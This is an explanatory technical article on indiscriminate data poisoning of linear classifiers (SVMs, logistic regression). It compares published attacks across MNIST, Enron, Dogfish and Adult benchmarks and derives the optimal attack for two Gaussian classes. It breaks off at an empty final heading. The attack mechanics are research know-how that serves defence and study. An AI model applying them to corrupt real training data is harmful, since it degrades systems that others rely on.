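# Which Learning Tasks and Data Distributions Are Vulnerable to Indiscriminate Data Poisoning

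## Poisoning with a fixed budget, and how the damage is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Many systems learn from material that strangers supply, such as emails that users report as spam, product reviews, and pages scraped from the web. Anyone who can add to that material has some influence over the trained model. Spam filters were among the earliest targets. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack in which the adversary sends spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block mail that its users want.

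In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training data to raise the model's overall test error. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, liken it to a denial-of-service attack, since the whole model gets worse. In targeted poisoning, the attacker instead wants to change the prediction on a single test point or a small fixed set of them, as in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025). In work on "unlearnable examples", the attacker alters the existing training set, often all of it, instead of adding a few points to a clean one.

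The harm from indiscriminate poisoning varies widely across tasks, even when the attack, the budget and the type of model stay the same. Explaining this variation requires carefully defining what the attacker may do and what counts as harm.

### The attacker and the learner

Steinhardt and colleagues model poisoning as a game with three steps, which later work has mostly kept. First, n examples drawn from the task's true distribution form the clean training set. Next, the attacker looks at this set and adds up to εn examples, called poison points. Finally, the learner trains a model on the combined set.

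The poison budget ε is the ratio of poison points to clean ones, so poison makes up ε/(1+ε) of the mixed training set. That is 2.9% for a budget of 3%, and half for ε = 1. The usual budget in experiments is 3%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses at most 3%, because a real attacker may control only a small fraction of the data. On its benchmarks, a 3% budget adds about 390 images to the 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s of MNIST 1–7, 124 emails to the 4,137 of the Enron spam dataset, and 54 points to the 1,800 of Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs.

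The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model, the loss function and the training algorithm. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the test set as well. Steinhardt and colleagues justify assuming a well-informed attacker with the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes attackers who know everything from two weaker kinds, those who know the training data and procedure but not the test data, and those who have only the training data. The well-informed attacker is the natural one to study when asking which tasks are vulnerable, because a task that withstands this attacker also withstands the weaker ones.

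On the other side of the game stands, in most of the theory, a linear classifier. An example consists of a vector of features x and a label y, which is either −1 or +1. The model has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it predicts the sign of w·x + b. The margin of an example is

m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the example lies far on the correct side of the decision boundary. What the learner would ideally minimise is the error rate, the share of examples with a negative margin. That is a hard function to optimise, so training minimises a convex surrogate loss in its place. The two common ones are

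hinge loss: ℓ(m) = max(0, 1 − m)

logistic loss: ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

A linear model with hinge loss is a linear support vector machine (SVM), and one with logistic loss is logistic regression. Training usually also includes L2 regularisation, a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² that discourages large weights, with the constant λ setting its strength. If L stands for the average over a set of points of the loss plus this penalty, then the learner picks the w and b that minimise

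L(clean points) + ε · L(poison points).

The poison points together have a weight of only ε, but they can still matter because a surrogate loss such as the hinge loss is unbounded. An example with margin −9 counts as one mistake in the error rate, but its hinge loss is 10. If such points make up 3% of the training set, they add 0.3 to the training objective, whereas clean points with margins of at least 1 add nothing. The learner can then lower the total loss by moving the boundary towards the poison, even though this raises the loss on some clean points.

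How negative those margins can get depends on where the attacker may put the points. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single unrestricted point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily, so a budget means little without some limit on where the points can go. The permitted region C is the set of feature values and labels that a poison point may take, and the application usually determines it. Pixels in a normalised image lie in [0,1], so all 784 features of a poisoned MNIST image must lie in that interval. Each feature in the Enron data is the number of times a word occurs in an email, so it must be a non-negative integer, but the poisoned email need not make grammatical sense.

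In other cases the researcher has to choose C, the set of allowed poison points. The features of Dogfish are internal outputs of a neural network with no natural bounds, and Koh and colleagues allow them any real value. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, confine each Dogfish feature to the range between its smallest and largest value in the clean data. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, rescale all features to [0,1] and let the attacker use any value in between, including fractional values for medical scores that are actually whole numbers from 1 to 10. They point out that this can only enlarge the attacker's options, so the highest training loss any attack reaches in their model is an upper bound on what a realistic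 attack could reach. They also fix the poison labels in advance, half in each class, whereas Suya and colleagues let the attacker choose them. Removing outliers before training in effect shrinks C further, but Suya and colleagues set C by the application alone when measuring a task's own vulnerability.

### Measuring the damage

The base error is the test error of the model that the learner trains on clean data only. The error increase is the test error after poisoning minus the base error, in percentage points. Both are measured on clean test examples, so the poison affects the measurement only through the model. They also depend on the learner as well as the dataset. For example, a linear SVM on MNIST 1–7 has a base error of 0.7% in Koh and colleagues' experiments, with λ = 0.01, and 1.2% in those of Suya and colleagues, with λ = 0.09.

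By the usual convention, which Suya and colleagues follow, an attack is effective when the increase in error exceeds the budget ε. At a 3% budget, an attack that adds 6.6 points of error counts as effective, while one that adds 2.7 points does not. Above this threshold, each per cent of extra data adds more than one point of error on average, but the threshold is only a convention. Suya and colleagues apply it loosely. They count Adult, a dataset of census records, as robust even though the best attack on an SVM raises the error by 3.2 points at a 3% budget.

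The error increase also does not account for the model's base error, its error before poisoning. Suya and colleagues note that the ratio of error increase to base error might matter more in security-critical applications, but they don't explore this further. Their results for linear SVMs at ε = 3% show that the choice of measure makes a difference. MNIST 4–9 and MNIST 6–9 are the tasks of telling apart those pairs of handwritten digits.

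| Task | Base error (%) | Error increase (points) | Increase ÷ base error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 0.15 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9 |

MNIST 6–9 is the hardest of the three to poison if damage is measured by the increase in error, but by far the easiest if it is measured by the ratio of poisoned to clean error. Poisoning raises the classifier's mistakes from three in a thousand to thirty, and someone who relied on the original error rate would probably not consider it robust.

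But the ratio becomes erratic when the base error is close to zero. Suya and colleagues built a filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of points nearest the decision boundary. Poisoning raises the SVM's error by about the same amount on both versions, 31.9 points on the original and 33.1 on the filtered one. But the base error falls from 2.9% to 0.2%, so the ratio jumps from 11 to about 165. On a test set the size of Enron's (1,035 emails), 0.2% is two mistakes. Researchers have settled on the error increase, and the vulnerability figures below are error increases unless otherwise noted.

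A high base error does not by itself make a task vulnerable. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression is only 51.2% accurate on clean data at predicting whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall, and poisoning at budgets from 5% to 20% lowers its accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The 49% error would be an odd reason to call this task vulnerable, and Costa and colleagues don't do so. Calling it robust would be almost as odd, because a model so close to chance has little accuracy to lose unless the attacker can push it below chance.

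Attackers rarely maximise the increase in error directly, for the same reason that learners do not minimise the error rate directly. Costa and colleagues' attacker instead maximises the logistic loss on the clean training data, which can rise with almost no further drop in accuracy. On Spambase, another spam dataset, raising the budget from 5% to 20% increases the loss the attacker achieves from about 908 to 998, while the drop in accuracy stays at 26 or 27 points.

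Attacks at equal ε are also hard to compare when their training sets differ in size. Lu and colleagues ran two existing attacks on MNIST 1–7 with the budget fixed at 3% and found that both became less effective as the clean training set grew. Some earlier attack papers used samples of 100 or 1,000 training points, so their results probably overstate the damage the same attacks would do on the full dataset.

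When samples are small, an attack designed with access to the test set may also overfit to it. Dogfish has more features than training examples, and at a 3% budget the best attacks raise a linear SVM's error to 31.8% on the clean test points but only 6.5% on the clean training points. Suya and colleagues interpret this gap as overfitting to those test points, so they also consider training error when judging how vulnerable Dogfish is. The error that matters, on fresh data from the same distribution, could be much lower than 31.8%.

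### Three meanings of "robust"

If poisoning raises the error on a task only slightly, whether the task is robust depends on which of three claims we mean by "robust", and each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that known attacks fail. Researchers run the best attacks they have against a learner at budget ε, and none of them raises the error much. Each run gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage but no upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist. Steinhardt and colleagues note that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that succeeds against a known set of them may still fail against a new one. Finding the best poison points is also a hard optimisation problem. Costa and colleagues search from five random starting points and keep the best result, and they stress that nothing guarantees it is the strongest attack available. In *Exploring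 the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) ask whether an attack that does little needs more work or faces some intrinsic barrier.

A stronger claim is that every possible attack fails against this learner. Here one fixes the learner (say, a linear SVM with a given λ), the budget ε and the permitted region C, and considers the quantity

max over all poison sets in C of size at most εn: test error of the model that this learner produces.

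The attack that reaches this maximum is the optimal poisoning attack. Experiments alone cannot show that the maximum is small. That requires a mathematical argument covering every admissible poison set, either an exact solution for a simple distribution or an upper bound computed for a particular dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues compute such upper bounds, subject to some approximations. A guarantee of either kind holds only for the learner analyzed, so the maximum has to be worked out again if the loss, λ or set of features changes.

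One can also claim that there is at least one training algorithm whose model stays accurate whatever points the attacker adds. This algorithm might differ from ordinary training, for example by discarding suspicious points, or by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. An algorithm with the correct classifier already built in would be immune to poisoning because it could ignore its training data, so the claim is interesting only for algorithms that must learn any of a whole family of tasks from data. Learning theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s as the malicious noise model, in which an adversary adds points of its choosing. Their results mostly concern worst-case distributions, which, as Lu and colleagues note, differ from the ones that arise in practice.

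Mixing up these claims leads to mistakes in both directions. The 31.9-point increase on Enron proves that a linear SVM with those settings is vulnerable, but some other algorithm might have learned to filter spam from the same poisoned emails. The 2.7-point increase on MNIST 6–9 shows that known attacks fail there. A much better attack could still exist, and Suya and colleagues ask whether datasets like the MNIST digits are inherently robust or merely resilient to current attacks. By "inherently" they mean robust against every attack on a linear learner, and they acknowledge that the properties they identify depend on the learner. They suggest that a stronger property would be desirable for someone publishing a dataset that many others will train on: any reasonable learner trained on it should be robust.

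## The same attacks on different benchmark datasets

The clearest evidence that some tasks are harder to poison than others comes from Suya and colleagues, who ran four strong attacks on seven datasets under the same conditions. The attacker always had a 3% poisoning budget, and the learner trained a linear SVM or logistic regression on the clean and poisoned data together, without removing outliers first. Earlier results were hard to compare across datasets because some researchers had tested an attack without comparing it with others, some had covered few models and datasets, and some had used poison points that the application would not allow.

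### The four attacks

In the influence attack, the attacker copies clean examples, flips the copies' labels, and moves their features in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the trained model's loss on the test set. If a step takes a point outside the permitted region, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted position.

In the KKT attack, the attacker first picks a model with high test error but fairly low loss on the clean training data, then solves for poison points that make this model satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These equations hold at the minimum of the training loss, so ordinary training on the poisoned data leads to the chosen model.

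The min-max attack uses the training loss as a stand-in for the test loss. It repeatedly adds the permitted point that the current model fits worst, updating the model each time. Koh and colleagues also required each point to have a low loss under a chosen bad model, because otherwise the learner may fit the poison poorly and stay accurate on clean data.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) introduced the fourth attack in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. It is called the "model-targeted attack", although the KKT attack also aims at a chosen model. The attacker adds one point at a time, choosing the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the bad target model, and retrains before choosing the next.

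All of these attacks except the influence attack need a bad model as a target. For the 2023 comparison, Suya and colleagues made target models with error rates from 5% to 70% by including examples with flipped labels in the training data. Each error increase they report is the highest from many attempts.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Training / test examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
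| MNIST 1–7 | Tell handwritten 1s from 7s | 13,007 / 2,163 | 784 |
| MNIST 6–9 | Tell handwritten 6s from 9s | about 12,000 / 2,000 | 784 |
| MNIST 4–9 | Tell handwritten 4s from 9s | about 12,000 / 2,000 | 784 |
| Adult | Predict from a census record whether someone earns over $50,000 | 15,682 / 7,692 | 57 |
| Dogfish | Tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish | 1,800 / 600 | 2,048 |
| Enron | Tell spam from legitimate email | 4,137 / 1,035 | 5,116 |
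| Filtered Enron | The same, without the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary | about 3% fewer than Enron | 5,116 |

The sizes for MNIST 6–9 and 4–9 are estimates based on the full MNIST collection, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten digits. The Adult sizes come from the 2020 experiments of Suya and colleagues, who discarded records to make the two classes equal in size. Their clean models had error rates of 21.5% (SVM) and 20.1% (logistic regression), which match the base errors in the 2023 comparison, so the data are almost certainly the same. The Dogfish features are the outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network.

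Suya and colleagues did not choose these seven learning tasks at random. They picked MNIST 4–9 as a digit pair that is easier to poison and MNIST 6–9 as one that is harder, so the gap between those two results from their selection. They included Adult and Filtered Enron to check whether a dataset's base error indicates its vulnerability.

### Damage at a 3% budget

The table gives base error in per cent and error increase in percentage points, with the datasets ordered by damage to the SVM.

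| Dataset | SVM: base error | SVM: error increase | Logistic regression: base error | Logistic regression: error increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 0.3 | 33.0 |

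The increase in test error varies widely across datasets. On MNIST 1–7, about 390 poison images cause the SVM to misclassify about 52 more of the 2,163 test images. On Enron, 124 poison emails cause it to misclassify about 330 more of the 1,035 test emails. Replacing the SVM with logistic regression changes each dataset's error increase by at most 1.2 percentage points. The ranking of datasets by error increase also stays the same, except that the two versions of Enron, which are nearly equal, swap places.

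The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of dataset. Suya and colleagues plotted the attacks' results separately for MNIST 1–7, Dogfish and Enron, at nine budgets from 0.1% to 3%, and found that the attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset. Since the attacks do well or badly on the same datasets, the differences between datasets more likely come from the tasks than from how well each attack suits certain data.

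This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks all took their bad models from the same label-flipping procedure. If that procedure misses the most damaging models the attacker could reach on, say, MNIST 1–7, all three attacks will miss them too.

Different attacks can also give different results on the same dataset. In their 2020 experiments, Suya and colleagues gave the KKT and model-targeted attacks the same target model and the same number of poisoning points. With 169 points against an SVM on Dogfish, the attacks reduced test accuracy to 71.8% and 71.7%, respectively. With 181 points against logistic regression, the model-targeted attack reduced it to 72.5%, but the KKT attack left it at 99.5%, a percentage point higher than without poisoning. The KKT attack's optimisation problem becomes highly non-convex with logistic loss, and the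 attacker's solver fails, so testing with that attack alone would have made logistic regression on Dogfish look safe.

The other main finding is that base error is a poor predictor of the damage from poisoning. A linear SVM misclassifies about one in five Adult records before poisoning, and poisoning adds only 3.2 points to its error. The error could have risen much further, since the classes are balanced and blind guessing would give an error of about 50%, but the poisoned model is still at 24.7%. On Filtered Enron, the clean model makes almost no mistakes, yet the same poisoning budget causes it to misclassify a third of the emails. Across the seven datasets, the rank correlation between base error and error increase for the SVM is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few datasets.

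Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the emails nearest the boundary, and poisoning did at least as much damage to it as to Enron. So the damage to Enron can't come mainly from emails that the clean model only just classifies correctly. The poisoned boundary must lie far from the clean one, or at least at a very different angle. A developer therefore can't treat a very low error on clean data as a sign of safety.

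### Results against learners that remove outliers

Koh and colleagues had already seen large differences between datasets in a setting that favours the learner more. Their learner discards the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. They scored suspicion in five ways: distance from the class mean, that distance measured only along the line between the two class means (the "slab" defence), loss under a model trained on all the data, distance from the few directions in which the data mostly vary, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against all five defences, so the results below are for whichever defence worked best.

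At a 3% budget, the min-max attack raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The KKT attack raised error to 22.5% on Enron and 27.8% on IMDB. The influence attack raised error on Enron to between 18% and 21%, depending on whether the attacker kept adjusting to the defence, but was too slow to run on IMDB. It raised error on Dogfish from about 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST 1–7. Koh and colleagues did not try the KKT and min-max attacks on Dogfish or MNIST 1–7, because the upper bounds certified by Steinhardt and colleagues had already shown that the possible damage there was limited.

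One reason these attacks get past the defences is that the attacker can put nearly all the poison in two places, one for each class. Poison points that sit close together have near neighbours, and fitting them reduces the training loss more than fitting scattered points would. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a linear SVM or logistic regression with a convex permitted region for each class, any model the attacker can produce with a given number of poison points can also be produced with no more points at only two distinct locations.

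Both studies found that Enron is easy to poison and MNIST 1–7 is hard. Enron is vulnerable with or without a defence, but the poisoned error is lower with one, as expected. It is 24% against the best of five defences and 34.8% with none. Suya and colleagues got 28.8% when they combined two of the defences.

Koh and colleagues guessed that attacks do more damage on Enron and IMDB because these datasets have more features and their classes are less linearly separable. The seven-dataset comparison gives some support to the first explanation. The datasets with more features than training examples (Dogfish and the two versions of Enron) have the largest increases in error, and Adult, with only 57 features, has one of the smallest. But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the three MNIST pairs all have 784 features and their error increases range from 2.4 to 6.6 points.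 IMDB also has about 17 times as many features as Enron, yet in Koh and colleagues' own results its error rose by 17 points, compared with 21 for Enron.

The guess that separable datasets resist poisoning fails if "separable" means only that some linear model makes few mistakes, because Filtered Enron is almost perfectly separable and suffers the most. Suya and colleagues keep the idea but measure separability by comparing the distance between the classes with their spread (Sep/SD) and with the width of the region where the attacker can place poisoning points (Sep/Size).

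### How far to trust the numbers

Dogfish has the least reliable figure in the comparison, because the attack overfits to its 600 test photographs. The gap between test and training error opens at the smallest budget that Suya and colleagues tried on the SVM:

| Poison budget (%) | Poison points | Error on clean training points (%) | Error on test points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
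| 0.1 | about 2 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 18 | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 54 | 6.5 | 31.8 |

The error on new photographs most likely lies between the two columns, because the learner fitted its model to the training points and the attacker tuned the poison to the test points. That range is wide enough that Dogfish resembles MNIST 4–9 at the lower end and Enron at the upper end.

The headline increase of 7.9 points corresponds to a poisoned error of 8.7%, which matches neither column. That is lower than the test error that two poison points cause, and the average over all 2,400 photographs would be about 12.8%. Suya and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the figure. Their description of Dogfish as moderately vulnerable is therefore best read as a judgement that takes the overfitting into account.

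The appendix table on the effect of data sanitisation also contains a mistake. It lists 8.7 as the error increase on Dogfish without a defence, but 8.7 is the poisoned error, the sum of the 0.8% base error and the 7.9-point increase. The conference slides of Suya and colleagues confirm this, giving 8.7% as the highest poisoned error. The Enron row does contain increases. The Dogfish value with the defence, 4.3, could be either. If it is an increase, the defence reduces the damage by 3.6 points, and if it is a poisoned error, by 4.8.

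On Enron, several attacks do less damage at a higher budget than at a lower one. Under mild conditions, the greatest possible damage cannot fall as the budget grows, so Suya and colleagues conclude that these attacks are suboptimal, though better tuning might help. For Enron this hardly matters, since a better attack could only make a vulnerable dataset look more vulnerable. It matters more for MNIST 1–7, MNIST 6–9 and Adult, because they are considered robust on the assumption that these same attacks are close to optimal.

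Better attacks have already raised the measured vulnerability of one dataset. Before Koh and colleagues improved the influence and min-max attacks, neither could raise the error on the defended Enron dataset above about 10%. The improved versions more than doubled that error with the same data and budget.

The same experiments also call for caution about MNIST 1–7. When Koh and colleagues dropped the slab defence, the influence attack raised test error from 0.7% to 4% with a 1% budget. That increase of 3.3 points is larger than the 2.4 points Suya and colleagues found at three times the budget with no defence at all. The two groups used different regularisation (λ = 0.01 and 0.09), and Suya and colleagues say that some of the earlier attacks generated invalid points. Either might explain the gap. Still, an increase of 3.3 points from a 1% budget counts as an effective attack by the usual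 convention, and both groups treat this dataset as hard to poison.

IMDB appears only in the appendix to the seven-dataset comparison, where poisoning raises the SVM's error by 19.1 percentage points. Suya and colleagues could not run the attacks on IMDB in a reasonable time, so they took this figure from Koh and colleagues, whose learner removed outliers. The figure therefore probably understates the damage to an undefended SVM and shouldn't be ranked with those for the other seven datasets. It implies a poisoned error of 31.0%, higher than the 29.2% that Koh and colleagues report against their best defence, so it presumably comes from a run against a weaker one.

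Small differences in the main comparison deserve little weight. Suya and colleagues give no error bars, explaining that rerunning the attacks with other random seeds gives almost identical results, but those reruns don't measure the sampling error from a finite test set. For an error rate of 3.6% on 2,163 images, the standard error is about 0.4 points, as large as the difference between some of the three most robust datasets. The difference between those three and Enron is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

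### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies that cover several datasets mostly measure something else. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave wrong labels to randomly chosen training images in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using all ten classes in each. With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy on MNIST and 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, while a linear SVM lost 5.0 and 6.0. Which dataset looks more vulnerable therefore depends on the model, but the study used 2,000 test images and a single random seed, so gaps of a point or two could be noise. Random mislabeling is also a weak attack, since crafted points do far more damage to Enron with a 3% budget.

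*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* covers 15 public datasets, more than any of the indiscriminate studies, but it counts the label changes needed for a targeted attack. In one handwritten-digit dataset, changing two labels out of thousands is enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a certain 0 as a 4. A dataset could have many such fragile test points and still resist indiscriminate poisoning, because different points may require different label changes, and the attacker has to make all of them within one budget.

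The 2026 experiments by Costa and colleagues are closer to those in the seven-dataset table, since their attacker does add crafted points. The heavy damage on Spambase fits the pattern on Enron, the other spam dataset. But their attacker has larger budgets, different rules and a different aim, so their figures can't simply be added to the table.

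## The strongest possible attack on two Gaussian classes

The best possible attack is very hard to find for a real dataset such as MNIST 6–9 or Adult. Suya and colleagues found it for a task simple enough to solve on paper, in which each example has one feature whose values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) within each class. The solution is exact, but it depends on an important restriction on the learner.

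### Optimal attacks on samples and on distributions

Suya and colleagues define two versions of the optimal attack. The finite-sample version is the set of poison points, within the budget ε and the permitted region C, that maximizes the trained model's error on fresh examples. This set depends on the particular clean examples in the training set.

The distributional version replaces both sets of points with probability distributions. The clean data have a distribution μc, and the attacker picks a poison distribution μp inside C and a weight δ between 0 and ε. The learner then picks the model h that minimises

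L(h; μc) + δ · L(h; μp),

where L is the average surrogate loss under a distribution. The optimal attack is the pair of μp and δ whose resulting model makes the most errors on μc. This version has no sampling noise, so it is much easier to analyse.

Results about distributions are useful in practice only if the two versions agree on large training sets. Suya and colleagues prove that they do under three conditions. The first is uniform convergence: with enough examples, the average loss on the sample is close to the average loss on the distribution for every model at once. The second is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount κ, so that a model with nearly the lowest loss must also be near the best model. The third is that a small change in the model's parameters changes its error by at most ρ times the size of the change. If the sample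 is large enough for the average losses to agree to within η, then with high probability the two optimal attacks reach errors that differ by at most

2ρ √(η/κ).

The guarantee improves slowly with more data. For a bounded hinge loss, the sample size needed grows as 1/η², so the bound shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. The true gap may shrink faster than the bound. Suya and colleagues say that the conditions hold for most properly regularised convex problems whose inputs have bounded densities, but a particular training set may still be too small. On Dogfish, where the attacks overfit to the test points, 1,800 examples are evidently too few for results on the sample to match those on the distribution.

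A second theorem lets the analysis ignore δ. An attacker may use less than the full budget, and using all of it isn't obviously always best. Suppose the best attack uses 1% when the limit is 3%. If every clean point is also a permitted poison point, the attacker can use the other 2% for points sampled from the mixture of clean data and poison that the learner already has. More data from the same mixture leads to the same model, so the full budget does at least as much damage as the smaller one. The condition that every clean point is permitted usually holds for a learner without a defence. It can fail when the learner discards outliers, since these may include clean points.

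The theorem also holds, including for learners with defences, if the set of models is convex and, for every model, there is some permitted poison whose loss has zero slope at that model. Such poison doesn't move the minimum, so the attacker can use it as filler. For a linear SVM, the filler can be two points with opposite labels whose effects on the weights and the bias cancel, if the permitted region is large enough.

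### A task with one feature

Suya and colleagues solve a task in which half of the examples have label −1 and features from N(γ1, σ²), the Gaussian distribution with mean γ1 and standard deviation σ. The other half have label +1 and features from N(γ2, σ²), with γ1 ≤ γ2. The attacker may use any feature value in [−u, u] with either label.

The learner minimises the hinge loss without regularisation. Its weight w can only be +1 or −1, while its bias b can take any value. With w = +1, the model predicts +1 to the right of the boundary x = −b. With w = −1, it predicts +1 to the left of the boundary x = b, which is the wrong way round for this task.

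Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The error of the model with w = +1 is

½ Φ((b + γ1)/σ) + ½ Φ((−b − γ2)/σ),

where the first term counts negative examples to the right of the boundary and the second counts positive examples to its left. Without poison the learner puts the boundary midway between the two means, and the base error is Φ(−(γ2 − γ1)/(2σ)). It depends only on the distance between the means relative to the spread.

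The attacker can raise this error by moving the boundary away from the midpoint or by getting the learner to switch to w = −1.

### How far poison moves the boundary

When b changes, the hinge loss of an example changes at one of three rates. An example with margin above 1 has zero loss and doesn't respond. An example with a smaller margin has slope −1 if its label is +1, and slope +1 if its label is −1. Averaged over the clean data, the slope is

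g(b) = ½ Φ((b + γ1 + 1)/σ) − ½ Φ((−b − γ2 + 1)/σ).

The first term is half the share of negative examples with a margin below 1, and the second is the same for positive examples. The function g rises steadily from −½ to ½ as b increases and equals zero at the bias the learner picks on clean data.

Poison with total weight ε can add any slope between −ε and ε. The learner settles where the clean slope cancels the slope of the poison, so the attacker can produce exactly those values of b for which g(b) lies between −ε and ε. To push b as far as possible, the attacker puts all the poison on one side. Points at −u with label +1 push b up until g(b) = ε, and points at u with label −1 push it down until g(b) = −ε. The boundary therefore moves by

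s = g⁻¹(ε) − g⁻¹(0),

where g⁻¹(ε) is the bias at which g equals ε. Suya and colleagues take the larger of the shifts in the two directions, but when the classes have equal size and spread the shifts are the same. The error after the shift is

½ Φ((γ1 − γ2 + 2s)/(2σ)) + ½ Φ((γ1 − γ2 − 2s)/(2σ)).

The size of the permitted region does not appear in this formula. A misclassified point at distance 3 has the same slope as one at distance 3,000, so moving poison further out does not change the boundary as long as w stays fixed.

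### When the weight flips

A poison point's distance from the boundary does matter for the flip from w = +1 to w = −1, because the learner picks the sign with the lower total loss, and a misclassified point's loss grows with that distance. The attacker therefore wants poison points that have a large loss under w = +1 and zero loss under w = −1.

The strongest attack needs only two poison locations, (−u, +1) and (u, −1). Any poison distribution produces some bias b under w = +1. If every poison point that raises b is moved to (−u, +1), every point that lowers b is moved to (u, −1), and the points with zero slope are split equally between the two, the combined slope stays the same, and so does b. No point's loss falls, so the two-location poison gives at least as much loss as the original.

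Suppose the attacker puts a share α of the poison at (−u, +1) and the rest at (u, −1). Under w = +1 their losses are 1 + u − b and 1 + u + b, and the learner settles at the b where g(b) = ε(2α − 1). Adding up clean and poison loss gives

L(clean, w = +1) + ε(1 + u) − b · g(b).

The slope of this expression in b is −b times the slope of g, so the expression is largest at b = 0. An attacker who wants a flip therefore chooses α to bring b as close to zero as the budget allows. The attack that moves the boundary instead puts all the poison at one end. If the class means are symmetric around zero, the best split for a flip is half and half, which leaves the boundary where it was and only raises the loss.

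Under w = −1 the same poison points cost nothing. Both have a margin of at least 1 at the best clean bias, b = (γ1 + γ2)/2, provided that |γ1 + γ2| ≤ 2(u − 1), which is one of the assumptions of the theorem. The learner flips when the expression above is at least as large as the clean loss of the best model with w = −1. The error is then

Φ((γ2 − γ1)/(2σ)),

which is 100% minus the base error.

The theorem's printed condition for a flip depends on the largest of three quantities, for b pushed fully down, b pushed fully up, and b = 0. The proof shows that the b = 0 quantity counts only if the budget is large enough to bring b to zero, meaning g(0) lies between −ε and ε. The printed condition omits this requirement, so it could include flips that no attacker can cause, though this makes no difference when the means are symmetric around zero.

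Suya and colleagues justify using the full budget here with the second condition of their theorem. Strictly, that condition doesn't apply, because two separate weights do not form a convex set. The conclusion still holds, because a larger ε widens the range of reachable b and raises the poison loss under w = +1, so neither form of attack gets weaker.

### Two worked examples

Let the means be −d and d, the spread σ = 1 and the budget ε = 0.03. The clean hinge loss of the best model has a closed form in terms of

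f(t) = tΦ(t) + e^(−t²/2)/√(2π).

It is f(1 − d) for w = +1 and f(1 + d) for w = −1, so the weight flips when

0.03 (1 + u) ≥ f(1 + d) − f(1 − d).

The first case has means of −2 and 2 and a base error of Φ(−2) = 2.28%. For the shift, g(b) = ½[Φ(b − 1) − Φ(−b − 1)] has to equal 0.03. At b = 0.124 the two values of Φ are 0.1905 and 0.1305, and half their difference is 0.0300, so the boundary moves by 0.124. The error becomes the average of Φ(−1.876) = 3.03% and Φ(−2.124) = 1.68%, which is 2.36%, so a 3% budget adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. For the flip, f(−1) = 0.083 and f(3) = 3.000, a difference of 2.917. Dividing by 0.03 and subtracting 1 gives u = 96.2.

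With means of −0.5 and 0.5, the classes overlap heavily and the base error is 30.85%. The attack moves the boundary by 0.085 and raises the error to 30.92%. The clean losses are now f(0.5) = 0.698 and f(1.5) = 1.529, so a flip requires a u of only about 26.7.

| | Means ±2 | Means ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base error | 2.28% | 30.85% |
| Shift of the boundary | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| Error after the shift | 2.36% | 30.92% |
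| Smallest u that allows a flip | 96 | 27 |
| Error after a flip | 97.72% | 69.15% |

In both examples, the attack raises the error by less than 0.1 percentage points until u reaches the threshold, where the error jumps by 38 points in one task and 95 in the other. Wide separation between the classes makes the classifier harder to flip, but a flip then does much more damage because the reversed classifier is wrong about everything the clean one got right.

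The thresholds are also far outside the range of the clean data. A sample of 10,000 points from either task would typically fit inside [−6, 6]. With u = 6, the attacker needs a budget of about 42% to cause the flip for means of ±2 and about 12% for means of ±0.5. If the learner is limited to w = ±1, an attacker with a 3% budget who has to stay within the range of the clean data can do almost nothing to either task.

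### The simulation

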